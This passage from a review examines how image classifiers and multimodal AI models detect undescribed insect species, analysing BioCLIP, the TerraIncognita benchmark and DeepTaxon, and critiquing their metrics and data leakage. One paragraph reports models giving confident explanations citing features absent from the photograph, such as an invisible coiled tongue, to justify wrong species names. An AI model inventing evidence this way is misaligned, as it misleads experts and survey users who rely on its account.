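| MSP | 86.7 | 86.0 |
| MLS | 86.5 | 87.6 |
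| Nearest neighbour | 80.9 | 86.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 82.1 | 87.0 |
| RMDS | 85.0 | 89.0 |
| ODIN | 83.5 | 69.8 |

Of the 24 post-hoc scores with results for both networks, 14 improved and ten got worse, although Chen and colleagues describe a general improvement. The nearest-neighbour score and the two Mahalanobis scores gained four or five points, while MSP, the best simple choice for a network trained from scratch, did not improve.

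BioCLIP's labelled training images include many moths, so Chen and colleagues removed every unknown species that appeared in those images. This left 1,537 of the 1,724 local species and 4,633 of the 4,662 Australian ones. They then took two vision transformers of the same design, one with BioCLIP weights and one with ImageNet-1K weights, and fine-tuned the last block of each on the 636 known species.

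| | BioCLIP weights | ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, local unknowns (AUROC) | 90.2 | 85.0 |
| MSP, Australian moths (AUROC) | 91.6 | 85.4 |
| MLS, local unknowns (AUROC) | 90.7 | 85.6 |
| MLS, Australian moths (AUROC) | 92.7 | 86.3 |
| Accuracy on known species | 91.1 | 83.6 |

The test excluded species that BioCLIP had seen in labelled images, so those images can't explain the five-point gap on local moths. A more likely explanation is that BioCLIP has better features for insects, which a survey team could use too. However, BioCLIP's training started from CLIP, and some of the "unseen" moths could have been among the captioned web pictures CLIP learned from.

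The gap may also overstate the value of BioCLIP. Chen and colleagues kept most of each network frozen, which probably hurt the ImageNet version more, since its features came from everyday objects and animals other than moths. It was even less accurate than the ResNet-50 trained from scratch. They also do not report results for the 187 local species they removed, which would have let readers estimate the leakage directly.

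Another experiment suggests that seeing a class in pretraining sometimes has little effect. Chen and colleagues tested BioCLIP without fine-tuning and chose the classes so that it had seen every known species in pretraining and none of the unknown ones. In northeastern North America, it named only 24% of the known moths correctly, and its AUROC on local unknown species was 65.2% with MSP and 77.9% with MLS. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 87.7% with MSP on the same species. Chen and colleagues think BioCLIP struggled because moths and butterflies make up less than 2% of the species in its training data. If so, a few stray pictures of a rare moth in the pretraining data should contaminate a test much less than thousands of pictures of zebras would.

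### Species that are rare on the web

Developers of the large models behind chatbots rarely publish their training data, so outsiders cannot tell which species to leave out of a test. *TerraIncognita* instead tests these models on insects so rare that the web should contain few or no labelled photographs of them. It also includes better-known insects for comparison.

| | Known | Novel |
|---|---|---|
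| Source | iNaturalist | field campaigns in Brazil, Ecuador and Panama |
| Species | 100 | 100 |
| Images | 200 | 237 |
| Families | 24 | 42 |
| Species with a species-level label | 100 | 12 |

The field team attracted insects at night with a lamp in front of a white sheet or shower curtain, and photographed them with cameras and smartphones. Of the 100 novel species, 61 are moths or butterflies. For most of the other 39 species, too, experts could identify only the order or family.

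"Novel" here means unseen by the model. The paper says in a footnote that proving a species new to science is beyond its scope, and that other entomologists may be able to identify many of the insects. Even the claim that the models had not seen these species is an assumption, because the researchers could not search the training data. The assumption is reasonable for an obscure Amazonian moth, but less so for the twelve species with full labels.

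The way the team chose the insects may have made the test easier. After an expert had examined each specimen, the team ran the pictures through commercial identification software and flagged an insect as potentially novel if the software found no match. This is a sensible way to remove common species, but an undescribed moth that looks almost exactly like a common one would probably get a match and so not be flagged, and such moths are the ones a detector is most likely to miss.

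### Scoring the answer "Unknown"

TerraIncognita prompts the model to act as an entomologist and fill in the insect's order, family, genus and species, writing "Unknown" wherever it isn't confident. The model can therefore reject an image without a novelty score or threshold. The main measure, discovery accuracy, counts an answer for a known species as correct if the model gives any species name, and an answer for a novel species as correct if the model writes "Unknown" at the levels where experts have no label.

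The table shows the results in per cent. The F1 score measures how accurately each model named the species of known insects. The last column gives an estimate of each model's score on novel images if it had named a random selection of them, at the same rate as it named known ones.

| Model | Known images given a species name | F1 for those species | Novel images correct | Novel images correct with random naming |
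|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 61.0 | 0.0 | 55.3 | 41.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.0 | 1.0 | 67.9 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.0 | 3.0 | 58.7 | 57.6 |
| o3 | 31.5 | 1.4 | 80.2 | 64.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 31.5 | 0.5 | 75.1 | 64.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 24.5 | 0.0 | 81.4 | 69.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 19.0 | 1.5 | 75.1 | 73.4 |
| GPT-4o | 16.5 | 0.4 | 77.6 | 75.3 |
| Qwen2-VL | 16.0 | 0.5 | 75.5 | 75.7 |
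| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.0 | 0.0 | 87.8 | 84.0 |
| Grok 2 Vision | 1.0 | 1.0 | 87.8 | 87.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.0 | 0.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |

Three models share the top score on novel images, 87.76%. They almost never named the known insects either, although the paper suggests that such models have learned to be cautious about novel ones. A program that always answered "Unknown" would very likely get the same score. That score is 208 of the 237 images, and "Unknown" would be wrong for exactly the other 29 if those show the twelve species with full labels. Twelve species should have about 28 images in total, since the novel species average 2.4 each.

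The paper doesn't give this breakdown, but its combined F1 score for Claude 3 Opus supports it. Constant abstention would produce 208 correct rejections, 29 errors on novel images and 200 on known ones, so

F1 = 2 × 208 / (2 × 208 + 29 + 200) = 64.5%

which is the published value. For GPT-4.1, the same formula gives 58.7% and the paper reports 73.3%. The published F1 scores must therefore use some other definition, which the paper doesn't explain, or contain errors. They are not a safe basis for ranking the models.

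The last column of the table takes the models' caution into account. A model that names a randomly chosen q% of all images loses credit on the 208 novel images without species labels and gains it on the other 29, if any species name counts there. Its expected score on novel images is

87.8 − q × (208 − 29) / 237

For GPT-4.1, q is 61, so random naming would score 41.7%. The model scored 55.3%, the lowest in the table but still almost 14 points better than random naming. o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the largest leads over random naming, at about 16 points each, while seven of the twelve models were within four points of it. Ranking the models by novel accuracy alone is therefore of little use.

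### Were the known species known?

GPT-4.1 gave a species name for 122 of the 200 known images, and its F1 score of zero means none of the names were right. Discovery accuracy still counts all 122 as successes, but it would give a score of zero to a model that couldn't identify the insects and gave no species names.

A photograph on iNaturalist doesn't make a species known to a model in any useful sense. No model scored above 3% F1 on the known images, so "Unknown" would have been the better answer for nearly all the known insects. TerraIncognita instead treats the low scores as a sign that models often answer "Unknown" even when the species is well documented.

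A fairer measure would give one point for a correct name, zero for "Unknown" and minus one for a wrong name. On the known images, GPT-4.1 would then score −122 and Claude 3 Opus would score 0, which reverses their order. The size of the penalty should depend on how the answers are used. An expert who checks every answer may prefer a guess to "Unknown", but a wrong name could hide a new species in a survey that nobody checks.

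The known and novel images also come from different sources. The researchers matched the two sets roughly by order, resolution and image quality, but a white sheet behind a moth could still indicate that the picture came from a light trap. The models also did much worse on novel insects at the taxonomic levels where both sets have labels. GPT-4.1's F1 score fell from 100% on known insects to 49.5% on novel ones for order, and from 44% to 17% for family. An undescribed species of beetle still belongs to the beetle order, so novelty at species level should not make the order that hard to name. The novel images may be harder, or errors on the few insects from rare orders may weigh heavily in the average. Testing the models on photographs of common species on the same white sheets would show how much of the abstention is due to the pictures.

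An entomologist also reviewed the models' explanations for about 20 images. One model identified a moth as *Rivula propinqualis*, citing its straw-yellow colour, its resting posture and faint stripes on its wings. Many unrelated genera share those traits, and *R. propinqualis* lives more than 1,000 km further north. The expert thought the moth might be an undescribed species. For another moth, a model cited a coiled tongue that isn't visible in the picture. The sample is too small to measure how common such errors are, but it shows that a plausible explanation is poor evidence for a species name.

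### Replacing the images

Publishing a benchmark can spoil it. Once the images are online with their labels, developers may include them in the next model's training data. The *TerraIncognita* team therefore planned to replace about a quarter of the images every three months for at least a year, starting with the oldest ones and those that models found too easy. At that rate, the whole set would change within a year. (Another passage promises more than 400 new samples a quarter, almost as many as the entire first release.)

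Replacing images protects against leakage but makes scores from different dates hard to compare. If one model scores 60% on the first set and a later model scores 60% on the fourth, the later model could be better, since the team would have removed the easy images in between. Rerunning old models on the new images would solve this, but only while their developers keep those models available.

The *TerraIncognita* project page describes only the first release, and no later one seems to have appeared. There also seem to be no published results on this abstention test for 2026 models. All twelve models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are poor evidence of what current models can do. The problems with discovery accuracy would affect newer models too.

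Reusing TerraIncognita's images doesn't necessarily test novelty detection. *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (He, Tan and Peng, 2026) uses the dataset to study how well small models place unfamiliar insects in the taxonomy. The paper describes questions with four possible answers, one always correct. The questions are hard because the three wrong answers are names that another model rates as similar to the picture, but "Unknown" is not an option.

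### DeepTaxon: unknown means absent from an index

Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *DeepTaxon*, avoid the question of what a model has seen. They define a species as unknown if a searchable index of labelled images doesn't contain enough evidence to identify it. Their main index has 400,000 iNaturalist photographs of 10,000 species. For each new photograph, the system works in three steps:

1. An image encoder finds the 16 species in the index whose photographs look most similar, with up to four examples of each.
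2. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compares the new photograph with the examples and writes out its reasoning.
3. It then either picks one of the 16 species or answers "Discovery".

The definition makes the boundary between known and unknown explicit, because anyone can look up whether the index contains the fish crow, even if nobody knows whether the model saw one in pretraining. Adding a few labelled photographs to the index makes the species known without retraining the model. When Wang and colleagues replaced the index with pictures of flowers or aircraft, the same model correctly named 99.2% of the flower test images and 67.4% of the aircraft test images.

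However, a species can be in the index without being among the 16 candidates. Even with the best encoder, the search missed the correct species for 20% of photographs of known species. Training treated "Discovery" as the right answer in such cases. The first training stage used 16,912 discovery examples, all apparently photographs of indexed species that the search had missed. This usefully teaches the model to reject 16 wrong candidates, but in a survey the model would report a well-known moth as a discovery whenever the search failed.

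Suppose one photograph in 100 shows an unknown species and the model judges the candidates perfectly. It would flag that photograph along with about 20 of the 99 known ones, so its precision would be about 5%. Searching for 32 candidates reduces the misses to 13%, but would raise precision to only about 7%. DeepTaxon correctly named 60.1% of known photographs with 16 candidates. The paper doesn't report how many of the remaining 39.9% it wrongly called discoveries, so its actual precision is unknown.

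The next table shows the percentage of unknown images that DeepTaxon flagged using the iNaturalist index. The MSP columns are for two classifiers, with thresholds that lower accuracy on known species by at most 5%.

| Unknown images | DeepTaxon | MSP, vision transformer | MSP, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | 15.6 | 9.2 | 13.6 |
| Dogs and wild relatives | 42.9 | 33.1 | 30.3 |
| Flowers | 49.4 | 26.2 | 11.2 |
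| Food | 95.7 | 74.5 | 33.4 |
| Cars | 99.8 | 77.0 | 20.8 |
| Aircraft | 99.9 | 92.9 | 43.5 |

DeepTaxon flagged nearly every aircraft but only 16% of the butterflies, the closest of these groups to the moths in the field tests. ViM with the ResNet-50 flagged slightly more of the butterflies, 18.9%. The dog result comes from just 175 images in three categories.

Wang and colleagues say that their system, DeepTaxon, avoids the usual trade-off between naming known species and detecting unknown ones, but their evidence is weak. One of the two thresholds they use for the older methods is so lenient that it accepts every training image, and a detector with that threshold will catch very few unknown species. DeepTaxon has no adjustable threshold, but it can still make false discoveries, and we can't compare it fairly with the older methods without knowing how many it makes.

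Some of the training data may also conflict with the definition. Wang and colleagues used some ImageNet-21K pictures as examples of species missing from the iNaturalist index because, they said, the two collections share no categories. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 269 animal categories that Lang and colleagues would remove. The effect is probably small, since filtering may have solved the problem and only about 250 of the training examples were of this kind.

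Pretraining leakage can also occur through species names. The image encoder and the language model were both trained on web data, and the candidates come with their scientific names. If the model recognises a butterfly from pretraining and its name isn't among the 16 candidates, the model can answer "Discovery" without comparing any wings. This shortcut would fail on an undescribed species, which has no name to recognise. Wang and colleagues did not test the system on undescribed species. The low score on butterflies suggests that the shortcut, if the model uses it at all, doesn't help much even with named species.
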